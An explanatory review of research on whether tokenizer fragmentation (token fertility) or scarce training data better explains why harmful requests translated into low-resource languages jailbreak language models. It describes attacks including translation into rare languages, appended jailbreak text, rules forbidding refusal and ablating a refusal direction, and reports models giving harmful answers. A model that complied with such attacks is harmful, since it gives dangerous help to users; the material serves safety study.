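# Does token fertility predict multilingual jailbreak success independently of training data volume?

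## Token fertility, training data and jailbreaks: the background

Developers give large language models such as ChatGPT safety training, which teaches them to refuse requests for help with crime, violence and similar harms. The refusals are most reliable in English. If someone translates the same request into Zulu or Bengali, the model is more likely to comply, which researchers call a multilingual jailbreak. One explanation is that the model has seen too little text, or too few examples of refusing, in the language. Another is that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the short pieces (tokens) a model reads, cuts words in rare languages into more pieces than English words. Token fertility is the average number of tokens per word. The question is whether fertility helps predict jailbreak success among languages with equal amounts of training data, or whether high fertility is only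 a symptom of scarce data.

### How a tokenizer learns its pieces

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Computers store text as bytes, and in UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, a plain Latin letter takes one byte while a letter in any other script takes two or more. Tokenizer training starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes. The procedure counts every pair of neighbouring pieces in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new piece, and adds that piece to the vocabulary. It then recounts and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose beforehand, about 100,000 for GPT-4 and 200,000 for GPT-4o. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

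In a mostly English corpus, "t" and "h" often appear together, so the tokenizer merges them into "th" early, then forms "the", and common words soon have a token each. A Gujarati letter takes three bytes, so the tokenizer needs two merges to rebuild even one letter, and those merges compete on raw frequency with thousands of English candidates. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that languages that are rare in the corpus therefore get fewer merges. Their words stay split into fragments of a few letters, single letters or, at worst, the separate bytes of one letter.

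Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, measured how many tokens text needs in 25 combinations of Indian language and script. On the tokenizers of GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 (a Chinese open model), Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, averages about one character per token. A larger vocabulary usually helps, but Santali in its own script, Ol Chiki, needs 12.8 times as many tokens as the same content in English on GPT-4's tokenizer and 13.7 times as many on GPT-4o's larger one.

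### Measuring fertility

For a text of $W$ words that a tokenizer turns into $T$ tokens, fertility is

$$F = \frac{T}{W}$$

For example, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the model, lists token counts for a greeting in 20 languages, under the company's earlier tokenizer and the new one. In the greeting, GPT-4o gives its name, says it is a new type of language model and adds that it is nice to meet you. In the figures below, words are counted by splitting the text at spaces.

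| Language | Words | Tokens, earlier tokenizer | Fertility | Tokens, GPT-4o tokenizer | Fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17 | 27 | 1.59 | 24 | 1.41 |
| Gujarati | 16 | 145 | 9.06 | 33 | 2.06 |

The Gujarati sentence has only about 90 characters, so the earlier tokenizer split many single characters into more than one token. One greeting is a small sample, and it probably understates how many more tokens Gujarati needs than English. The greeting takes 5.4 times as many tokens in Gujarati as in English with the earlier tokenizer and 1.4 times as many with the new one, whereas Arimbur and colleagues found ratios of 7.7 for GPT-4 and 1.8 for GPT-4o across 2,009 professionally translated sentences.

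The formula requires a word count, but Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese do not put spaces between words. *Beyond Fertility* (Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 to 2.4 tokens per word for Chinese and 1.2 to 1.3 for English, but the Chinese figure depends on how the text is split into words. For this reason, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026), which compares a model's internal representation of its assistant role across 31 languages, uses tokens per character instead. The per-word measure gave the same result in the 26 languages where it exists.

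Tokens per character also has a flaw, because a Chinese character carries far more content than a Latin letter. OpenAI's greeting takes 24 tokens in both Chinese and English on the GPT-4o tokenizer, but that is about 0.7 tokens per character in Chinese and 0.3 in English, so Chinese looks more than twice as fragmented. Arimbur and colleagues avoid both units with a parity ratio, which divides the tokens for a set of sentences by the tokens for their English translations. The ratio requires parallel text, and it makes a tokenizer that handles English badly look better than it is.

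An average can also hide how the splitting falls. Suppose that one tokenizer keeps half of a language's words whole and cuts the rest into three, and that another cuts every word into two. Both have a fertility of 2. Nayeem and colleagues propose the single-token retention rate, the percentage of words on a fixed list that survive as one token:

$$\text{STRR} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big(|T(w_i)|=1\big)$$

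where $|T(w_i)|$ is the number of tokens for word $w_i$. The first tokenizer scores 50 and the second 0. On lists of 1,000 common words and their translations, six tokenizers kept nearly all the English words whole, and Hindi scored lowest on every one of them. The rate does not register how badly the remaining words break up, so it supplements fertility and cannot replace it.

Token fertility also depends on grammar. Languages such as Turkish build long words by stacking endings, and long words need more tokens even from a good tokenizer. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) controls for this by comparing Bashkir, a language of Russia, with Turkish, which forms words in the same way but has much more text. Bashkir words split into more tokens, which the paper attributes to the scarcity of Bashkir text, since neither word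 structure nor the Cyrillic script accounts for the difference.

### What "training data volume" can mean

Developers use text in a language at three stages, and the amount can differ widely between them. The tokenizer's training text determines which merges enter the vocabulary. The model learns the language from pretraining text, which makes up the bulk of the data. Safety-training examples come last and show the model which requests to refuse.

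The text used to train a tokenizer can easily differ from the text used to pretrain the model, because developers reuse tokenizers. Arimbur and colleagues found that Sarvam-M, an Indian model, produces exactly the same token counts as Mistral-Nemo, whose tokenizer it inherited, and that DeepSeek's V4 models keep the vocabulary and merges of V3. A company that reuses a tokenizer can add any amount of Hindi to pretraining without changing Hindi's fertility.

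Fertility depends on both the text used to train the tokenizer and the rule that divides text into words before merging begins. *TokEval* (2026) describes the expected effect of the training text, which is that a tokenizer whose vocabulary specializes in a few languages falls back on bytes or near-bytes for the others. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) varied the share of Nepali in a tokenizer's corpus, with vocabulary and corpus size fixed, and traced a limit on fertility to the word-division rule. If that rule does not treat vowel signs as parts of words, it cuts words at those signs, and more Nepali text cannot repair the cuts.

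The number of safety examples in each language is the hardest quantity to observe, because laboratories rarely publish the language mix of these examples. Yoo and colleagues note that they could see neither the pretraining nor the post-training data of Qwen3, the model they studied. Researchers therefore use proxies, nearly all of them for pretraining text.

The most common proxy for training data volume is a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, call a language high-resource above 1% of the archive, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1% and low-resource below that. The low-resource band is very wide. *UnifiedCrawl* (2024) counts more than 41 languages that make up less than 0.01% of the data. The share also describes the web, not the data a company selects from it. Yoo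 and colleagues suspect that Qwen3, which comes from a Chinese developer, was trained on much more Chinese than Common Crawl would suggest.

Others use the size of a language's portion of mC4, a cleaned multilingual corpus that Google built from Common Crawl. Corpus sizes in bytes or tokens can mislead because languages need different numbers of each to express the same content. In *A Bit of a Problem*, Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024) found that Burmese takes 5.1 times as many bytes as English and Georgian 4.3 times, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much as 230 megabytes of English. Token counts make fertility part of the measure of data volume, since a tokenizer that breaks a language into five times as many pieces makes its corpus look five times larger. Correcting for bytes may matter less than these ratios suggest. When Arnett and colleagues used corrected sizes to predict model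 performance by language, the fit improved, but not significantly (p = 0.13).

Resource tiers are coarser still. The best-known scheme, from Joshi and colleagues (2020), sorts languages into six classes by the quantity of annotated corpora in two linguistic archives and the number of Wikipedia articles, according to *In Data or Invisible* (2026). It does not measure any model's training text. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers and found no agreed meaning of "low-resource"; the criteria ranged from labelled data to numbers of speakers. Jailbreak studies also label languages inconsistently. One 2023 study classes Hindi as high-resource, while Yoo and colleagues class it as medium-resource. Yoo and colleagues also class Bengali as medium-resource in their table of languages but as low-resource in their list of test languages taken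 from Deng and colleagues.

### What counts as a successful jailbreak

In a jailbreak study, researchers send a model harmful requests, and people or a second model label the replies. The attack success rate is the share of requests whose replies are labelled harmful. The refusal gap is the difference between the model's refusal rates in English and in another language or script. Many replies in rare languages are neither harmful nor refusals, because the model has misread the request, translated it or replied off topic. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of jailbreaks in seven African languages, labels these replies "deflected" and the others "jailbroken" or "refused".

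In their tests, GPT-3.5 refused 56.3% of harmful prompts in English but only 17.8% in the African languages. Jailbroken replies barely changed, from 39.9% to 38.1%, while deflections, the third label, rose from 3.8% to 44.1%. A study that counted every non-refusal as a success would have reported that the jailbreak success rate rose from 44% to 82%. Deflection is therefore worth checking for in every result about fragmented languages.

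The labelling is also least reliable in these languages, where fertility tends to be high. Akinode and colleagues had native speakers re-label 1,500 replies and found that their automated judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the speakers less often in lower-resource languages and in less commonly supported scripts.

### The 2023 findings

Two studies in 2023 made the problem widely known. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an English benchmark, into twelve languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back. Human annotators marked each reply as a bypass, a rejection or unclear, and the success rate was the share of bypasses. It was under 1% in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. The often-quoted 79% is the success rate for an attacker who tries four low-resource languages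 on each request and succeeds if any one works. The same calculation gave 22% for four medium-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones. In Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of the replies were unclear, which held their success rates down to 29% and 16%. Yong and colleagues attributed the results to the unequal supply of safety-training data, but acknowledged that they had shown how the attack works and not why.

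Deng and colleagues first tested ChatGPT on 15 prompts in 30 languages, and its rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. They then had native speakers translate 315 prompts into nine languages to make MultiJail. The rates on this larger set were lower, but the pattern held. ChatGPT's rate was 4.3% in high-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource ones, and GPT-4's was 3.6% and 10.2%. Both were under 1% in English. Adding a known English jailbreak text to each prompt raised the rates sharply in all languages, to an average of 81% for ChatGPT, and mostly removed the differences between high- and low-resource languages. Their explanation for the original gap was that models learn many languages in pretraining, while safety training is mostly in English.

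Neither study used fertility as a variable. Both tested GPT-4, and ChatGPT at the time had the same tokenizer, so the results allow a rough comparison of fertility and data scarcity. In Yong and colleagues' results, scarcity looks like the better predictor. All four of their low-resource languages use Latin letters, which this tokenizer splits much less than Indian scripts. Mizo, a Latin-script language of India with little web text, needs about twice as many tokens as English, while Bengali needs 5.9 times as many. Yet prompts in Zulu succeeded four times as often as prompts in Bengali, which succeeded 13% of the time.

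In MultiJail the order is reversed. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28% of the Bengali prompts, and the tier average implies about 8% for Swahili and Javanese, which use Latin letters and have a smaller share of Common Crawl than Bengali. This looks like an effect of fragmentation, but a model would also give more unsafe answers in Bengali if it understood Bengali better than Javanese.

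## Why the two causes are hard to separate, and what each predicts

In most languages, high fertility and scarce data occur together because a shortage of text causes both. Bengali is unusual because it breaks into more tokens than Javanese despite having more web text. The diagram traces the main routes from scarce text to a missed refusal, and its last line shows how fertility can be high without a shortage of text.

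```
scarce text -> few merges -> high fertility -> weak understanding -> missed refusal
scarce text -> little pretraining -----------> weak understanding -> missed refusal
scarce text -> few safety examples --------------------------------> missed refusal

script, grammar or word-division rule -> high fertility -> (as in the first line)
```

In the fragmentation account, the model receives words in the rare language as strings of short pieces and has to build their meaning from parts that mean little alone. Fragmentation might also leave the general meaning intact and weaken only the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) proposes a version of this account, the hypothesis that fertility influences how well safety training carries over from one language to another.

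According to the data-scarcity account, the model would understand the language poorly even with an ideal token vocabulary, because it was trained on too little text in that language. The safety-coverage account concerns only the last stage of training. The model may fully understand a harmful request and still answer it, because all its refusal examples were in other languages or another script. For instance, a developer could train a model on thousands of Hindi refusals in Devanagari and none in the Latin letters that many Hindi speakers type.

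### Evidence for the separate links

There is good evidence that fragmentation makes text harder to model. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) compared character strings that narrowly made it into a tokenizer's vocabulary with strings that narrowly missed it. A model can give the same characters about 17 times less probability when they lack a token of their own. Strings on either side of the cut-off are about equally common, so data volume can't explain the difference.

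Fragmentation probably does more damage where data is scarce. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained models with 54 tokenizers on the same mix of text, which included 31 languages. They scored each model in bits per byte, the average number of bits it needs to predict one byte of text (lower is better). The less training text a language had, the more its score varied from tokenizer to tokenizer, with a rank correlation of −0.52. A regression that adds separate effects of fertility and data volume would miss this, because it treats an extra token per word as equally harmful in every language.

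The pattern may reverse in languages with no training text. In *TokEval*, more fragmentation was associated with worse bits per byte in the 31 languages the models had trained on. Across 215 languages, including 184 that neither the tokenizers nor the models had seen, the tokenizers that fragmented more did better (a correlation of −0.57). The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the vocabulary and the language. Merges learned from English or Russian probably suit an unseen language worse than plain bytes do.

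It is less clear that fragmentation blocks the transfer of training from English. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) pretrained 39 models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, changing only the tokenizer. When they replaced a tokenizer built for 419 languages with one built for these five, the models represented a sentence and its translation more similarly in their early and middle layers. But the benefit of adding English text to another language's training data hardly changed, and all the tokenizer effects were under half a percentage point. French gained most from the English text, while Arabic and Chinese did worse with it, regardless of tokenizer.

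So a barrier between scripts seems to remain even with a better vocabulary. In a study across languages, this barrier could easily look like an effect of fragmentation, since languages in other scripts usually have higher fertility. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of the five languages is rare and the experiment measured text prediction, not refusals.

*LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites a finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training, cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. This difference is consistent with the safety-coverage account, but data scarcity would also produce it, since a model that reads a language badly should gain less from safety training.

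### What a control leaves in the estimate

A regression estimates how each variable relates to jailbreak success with the others held fixed. Holding data volume fixed leaves only the differences in fertility that come from something else, such as script, long words or a poor word-division rule like the one that *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* found for Nepali. These are the differences needed to test whether fertility predicts jailbreak success among languages with equal amounts of data. But the control also removes the fertility differences that scarce text causes, and those may do just as much harm.

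Holding fertility fixed creates the opposite problem. It removes the harm that scarce text does through the vocabulary, so the coefficient of data volume understates the benefit of adding text and retraining the tokenizer. A regression without controls mixes the two effects. Lundin and colleagues found that accuracy on knowledge questions fell as fertility rose in all 50 of their regressions, and warned that the slopes probably mix a direct effect of tokenization with an effect of data availability.

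An invented example shows how much a control can change. Suppose researchers measure fertility (F), data volume (D) and attack success rate (S) in several languages, and standardize each variable so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fertility and success correlate at 0.6, data volume and success at −0.7, and fertility and data volume at −0.8. With both predictors in the regression, the coefficients are

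$$\beta_F = \frac{r_{FS} - r_{FD}\,r_{DS}}{1 - r_{FD}^2} = \frac{0.6 - 0.56}{0.36} \approx 0.11$$

$$\beta_D = \frac{r_{DS} - r_{FD}\,r_{FS}}{1 - r_{FD}^2} = \frac{-0.7 + 0.48}{0.36} \approx -0.61$$

Without controlling for data volume, a language one standard deviation higher in token fertility has an expected jailbreak success rate 0.6 standard deviations higher. Controlling for data volume reduces this difference to 0.11. The other 0.49 arises because high-fertility languages tend to have less training data.

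These coefficients are sensitive to small changes in the correlations. If the correlation between fertility and success were 0.7 instead of 0.6, the coefficients would be 0.39 and −0.39, and the two causes would look equally strong. With ten languages, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.6 runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so sampling error alone could easily produce either result.

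Ten languages are also too few to detect most effects. The relevant quantity is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between two variables after removing what a third variable predicts in each. With $n$ languages and one control, the test statistic is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{1-r^2}}$$

With $n = 10$ languages, the t statistic must exceed 2.365 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, which requires a partial correlation larger than about 0.67 in absolute value. In the invented example, the partial correlation is 0.09 for fertility and −0.46 for data volume, so a ten-language study would find neither significant, even though data volume accounts for most of the pattern. At these correlations, data volume would need about 20 languages to reach significance, and fertility about 440. A small study that finds fertility "not significant" after controlling for data volume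 therefore provides very little evidence about whether fertility has an independent effect.

A poor measure of data volume makes fertility's effect look larger than it is. If fertility has no effect, but true data volume correlates at −0.75 with success and at −0.8 with fertility, then fertility and success will still correlate at 0.6. If researchers then control for data volume using Common Crawl share, and that share correlates at 0.9 with true volume, the regression will give fertility a spurious coefficient of 0.24. Real studies are likely to contain some of this error, because researchers can count tokens exactly but usually estimate data volume from a proxy.

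Yoo and colleagues ran a regression of this kind over 30 languages. Their outcomes were two properties of the "assistant axis", a direction in the internal activations of Qwen3-32B that separates its default assistant role from other characters. Fertility correlated at −0.755 with the length of the axis and at −0.875 with its similarity to the English axis. After they controlled for Common Crawl share, fertility no longer predicted the length (p = 0.54). It still predicted the similarity, with a coefficient of −0.43, compared with 0.49 for Common Crawl share. Whether fertility had independent predictive value therefore depended on the outcome, and neither outcome was jailbreak success.

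### Fragmentation can also lower attack success

A model can only give a harmful answer to a request it has understood:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{understands}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{understands})$$

Fragmentation may push these two factors in opposite directions. If it weakens the harm signal, the model complies with a larger share of the requests it understands, but it also understands fewer requests. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the model deflects every request it fails to understand.

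| Tokens per word | Understands | Complies if it understands | Harmful answers | All non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2.5 | 90% | 30% | 27% | 37% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 20% | 60% | 12% | 92% |

Across the four rows, harmful answers rise and then fall, while non-refusals keep rising. Fertility has a correlation of −0.05 with harmful answers and 0.91 with non-refusals. Two studies could therefore collect identical replies and reach opposite conclusions about fertility if one counted harmful answers and the other counted non-refusals. Both could avoid this by reporting deflections separately, as Akinode and colleagues do.

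The formula leaves out two complications. A model may understand a request and comply, but write the answer so badly that it is useless. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of refusals in African languages, warns that poor writing can look like a failure to assist, so a test that ignores language quality may overestimate safety. A model may also decline because it cannot handle the request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that these refusals have different internal directions from safety refusals, but a judge who sees only the reply could count both as safe.

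### The refusal direction

The three accounts also differ about what goes wrong inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in the space of activations largely controls refusal. Removing it from chat models made them answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. To find it, researchers take a layer and a token position near the end of the prompt and subtract the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones:

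$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They repeat this across layers and positions and keep the candidate whose removal reduces refusals most. Removal means deleting the part of each activation $\mathbf{x}$ that points along the direction, where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

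In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 14 languages. The direction they extracted from English prompts also controlled refusal in the other languages. Removing a direction extracted from German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance to about 90% or more in nearly every language. The models therefore seem to use the same refusal mechanism in all the languages where they refuse reliably.

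Wang and colleagues attribute the success of translated jailbreaks to an earlier step, in which the model's activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The two kinds of prompt form clearly separate clusters in English and overlap more in other languages. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. However, the score alone is a poor predictor of jailbreaks. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

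If fragmentation is the cause, the short pieces carry so little meaning that the harm signal is still weak at the layer where refusal normally starts. Results from von Rad and colleagues make such a delay plausible. In their 16-layer model, English and German sentences aligned closely at layer 10 with a tokenizer built for those two languages, but only at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer. If scarce data is the cause, the harm signal is also weak, but a better tokenizer would not strengthen it.

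On the safety-coverage account, the harm signal is present but fails to trigger the refusal direction. Researchers can look for this failure because the two signals appear at different tokens. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the formatting tokens after it cluster by whether the model refuses. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) calls a missing harm signal an upstream failure and an unused one a downstream failure. Fragmentation and data scarcity both predict mainly upstream failures, so activations alone are unlikely to tell them apart.

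Two studies found that the refusal direction works much less well in rarer languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, all written in Cyrillic. The model complied with 24.7% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, compared with 4.9% in English. These rates count every reply that is not a refusal, so they may include many deflections. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

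These languages share a script but clearly were not equally protected. Belarusian has more resources than the other two, which fits the data scarcity explanation, but it probably also has lower fertility because it is close to Russian and can reuse Russian merges. Ivanova did not measure fertility. The layer results are mixed evidence for a delay. Ivanova extracted the English direction at layer 30, and the Bashkir direction matched it best at layers 35 to 40, as expected if the model assembles fragments late. The Tajik direction, however, matched it best earlier, at layers 20 to 25.

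In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the English refusal direction survives in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They computed the same harmful-minus-harmless difference in each language and projected it onto the English direction, where 100% would mean full recovery. Recovery was below 10% in almost every combination of language and model. On literal translations, it was between −1.6% and 1.0% for Hausa, which uses Latin letters, and between −7.4% and 2.1% for Amharic, which uses the Ge'ez script. If fragmentation were the main cause, recovery should have been clearly higher for Hausa, assuming these tokenizers split it less than Amharic. But recovery for Swahili was 27% in Llama and −7% in Mistral, so the choice of model can matter more than script.

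### Predictions for the four designs

All three accounts could be partly true, so results may fall between the predictions in the table. The predictions also assume that the model understands most requests, because heavier fragmentation could otherwise lower attack success. Comparing two languages with similar resources, or swapping the tokenizer, can isolate the effect of fragmentation but does little to distinguish data scarcity from safety coverage. Comparing one language written in two scripts can separate all three, provided the script with more tokens isn't also the one with less text and fewer safety examples.

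| Design | Fragmentation | Data scarcity | Safety coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression across many languages, with data volume included | Fertility keeps a clearly positive coefficient | Fertility's coefficient falls to about zero | Success depends on the number of safety examples, which neither variable measures directly |
| Two languages with similar resources and different scripts | Higher success in the language that takes more tokens | Similar success in both | Higher success in the language with fewer safety examples, whatever its fertility |
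| One language in two scripts | Higher success in the script that takes more tokens | Higher success in the script with less pretraining text | Higher success in the script missing from safety training, even if it takes fewer tokens |
| Tokenizer swap with the same language and data | Lower success with the tokenizer that splits the language less | Little change | Little change |

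## Correlations and regressions across many languages

The 2023 studies found that models gave harmful answers most often in the languages with the least data, but not all newer models follow that pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models on MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' set of 315 prompts in ten languages. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model gave harmful answers most often in English.

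### How far the pattern still holds

The 61 configurations come from 16 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues ran most models at four settings of sampling randomness and collected ten replies per prompt, about 1.9 million in total. GPT-5.2 scored each reply from 5 (a clear refusal) to 1 (harmful step-by-step help). Irrelevant or incoherent replies, 0.7% of the total, counted as missing, so deflections did not inflate the success rates.

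A raw success rate mixes the safety of the model, the difficulty of the prompt and the effect of the language. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i (A_{jL} - D_{iL})}}$$

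$$A_{jL} = \theta_j + \delta_{jL}, \qquad D_{iL} = \beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL}$$

where $A_{jL}$ is the model's safety in that language and $D_{iL}$ is the difficulty of the prompt in it. The model's general safety is $\theta_j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ is its adjustment for the language. The difficulty of the prompt in English is $\beta_i$, $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty that the language adds for all models, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the difficulty peculiar to that prompt in that language. The factor $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. For instance, with $\alpha = 1$, a model whose safety exceeds a prompt's difficulty by 2 responds safely 88% of the time. If the language adds 1 to the difficulty, the rate falls to 73%.

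The reversed pattern appeared in all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model, and two of the five configurations of Anthropic's Claude. Attacks on Grok succeeded 35.2% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali, its lowest rate. OpenAI's models often kept the older pattern, with the highest rates in Swahili or Javanese. On a second benchmark, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, this time including eight of OpenAI's. The results therefore depend on the test prompts as well as the model.

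Grok probably did not look safer in Bengali just because it failed to understand the prompts. Zhang and colleagues used a second model to check Grok's replies, and it classified 2.2% of them as showing incomprehension. Correcting for these replies changed the jailbreak success rate by under 1%, and English remained the least safe language.

Neither fragmentation nor data scarcity predicts this result, because English has the lowest fertility and the most training text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts may work best in English because people wrote them in English, and that safety filters may react more readily to tokens from rare languages. If the second idea, which they call speculative, is right, fragmentation would help protect against jailbreaks. They could not tell whether the cause was tokenization, training data, the rewards used in safety training or the internal mechanism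 of refusal.

A regression that pools all models would average two opposite patterns and could easily miss a fertility effect that exists in only some models. In the item response model, a fertility effect would show up mostly in $\delta_{jL}$, because each company has its own tokenizer and $\gamma_L$ is the same for all models. Outside English, the estimates of $\delta_{jL}$ are mostly negative (less safe) for GPT and Claude and mostly positive for Grok and DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues did not compare these estimates with token counts.

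The study also found problems in MultiJail that would affect any such regression run on it. Native speakers rated 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found noticeable faults in 11%. One translation turned a request to hot-wire a car into a request to warm one, and a model that answers the harmless version can count as jailbroken. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, so these errors probably don't cause the gaps between languages. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 prompts as benign or mostly harmless.

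Random variation between replies is a larger problem. A single factor, roughly a model's general tendency to refuse, explained 24% of the variance in the results with one reply per prompt and 73% with ten. Replies in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili varied the most between attempts. Sampling one reply per prompt therefore measures success least precisely in the languages that matter most here, and this noise weakens any correlation with fertility or data volume.

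The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study were all small (the mini, nano and Haiku versions), so the results may not apply to those companies' larger models.

### Capability as a third variable

How well a model knows a language may predict its refusals better than the language's resource tier does. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) sent the 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, to six models in ten languages. Across the eight languages that a multilingual general-knowledge exam covers, models tended to give more unsafe answers where they scored lower on the exam (Spearman rank correlation −0.70).

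The correlation differs greatly between the six models, which a single figure doesn't show. The last column of the table gives the correlation for each model, calculated from the rates and accuracies that Atil and colleagues published.

| Model | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, Bengali | Correlation of accuracy with unsafe answers, eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 54.0% | −0.97 |
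| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 38.0% | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 44.5% | −0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 15.5% | −0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 8.0% | −0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 1.5% | +0.31 |

In the four open models, accuracy predicts the languages' safety ranking well, and the gaps between languages are large. GPT-4o's correlation is also strong, but its rates range only from 3% to 8%, a difference of ten answers out of 200. Claude Sonnet 4's correlation has the opposite sign, and English was one of its least safe languages.

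Controlling for capability is awkward because fragmentation and scarce text are both thought to harm refusals by weakening the model's understanding. Adding accuracy to a regression of jailbreak success on fertility removes this part of fertility's effect. The remaining coefficient would test only the narrower claim that fragmentation weakens the signal that a request is harmful while leaving its general meaning intact. A regression on fertility and data volume without accuracy is the better test of whether fertility predicts success on its own.

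The correlation also depends on the attack. Atil and colleagues repeated the test with two jailbreak methods, one that rewrites the request as a logical formula and one that adds rules forbidding the model to refuse. With plain requests, English was the safest language and Telugu the third least safe. With both jailbreak methods, Telugu became the safest, and English was the least safe under the logical formulas. In Qwen2.5 7B, the rules against refusing raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.5% to 99% in English, but only from 47.5% to 58% in Telugu. Atil and colleagues suggest that a model needs to know a language well to follow a complicated attack. Poor understanding also makes harmful answers fall at high fertility, although in Telugu it could equally be caused by scarce data.

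This reversal also has exceptions. The same rules raised GPT-4o's rate to 82% in Bengali and 15% in English. Atil and colleagues left invalid replies out of their unsafe rates, so some of the apparent safety in Telugu may be deflection.

### Fertility and accuracy in African languages

Lundin and colleagues used 50 regressions to examine the link from fertility to capability. They gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in five subjects, from elementary mathematics to international law, translated into 16 African languages. For each subject and each of the ten models with a usable tokenizer, they fitted a line predicting accuracy from tokens per word.

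All 50 slopes were negative, ranging from −0.002 to −0.185. The steepest was for Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics, where each extra token per word went with a drop of 18.5 percentage points. Only 24 slopes were significant at the 5% level, and 12 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Fertility explained 24% to 52% of the variance in the 24 significant regressions and under 10% in 14 of the others. On questions about global facts, no slope remained significant after the correction.

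All 50 slopes are negative, but this is weaker evidence than 50 independent results would be. The regressions all use the same languages, and different tokenizers usually split the same languages heavily. If the languages with high fertility also have the least training text, every model will do worse in them, and all 50 slopes will be negative even if fertility has no effect.

The printed t statistics also imply 17 data points in each regression, one more than the 16 African languages. If the extra point is English or French, it would steepen the slopes, because both have low fertility, high accuracy and abundant data.

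DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model, from the same base model as V3, and the two have almost the same tokenizer. R1's slopes were flatter than V3's in four of the five subjects, and none of R1's slopes was significant. R1 was also more accurate in the African languages, averaging 67% against V3's 54%. This suggests that later training can reduce the penalty associated with fragmentation without much change to the tokenizer, although the standard errors are too large to be sure.

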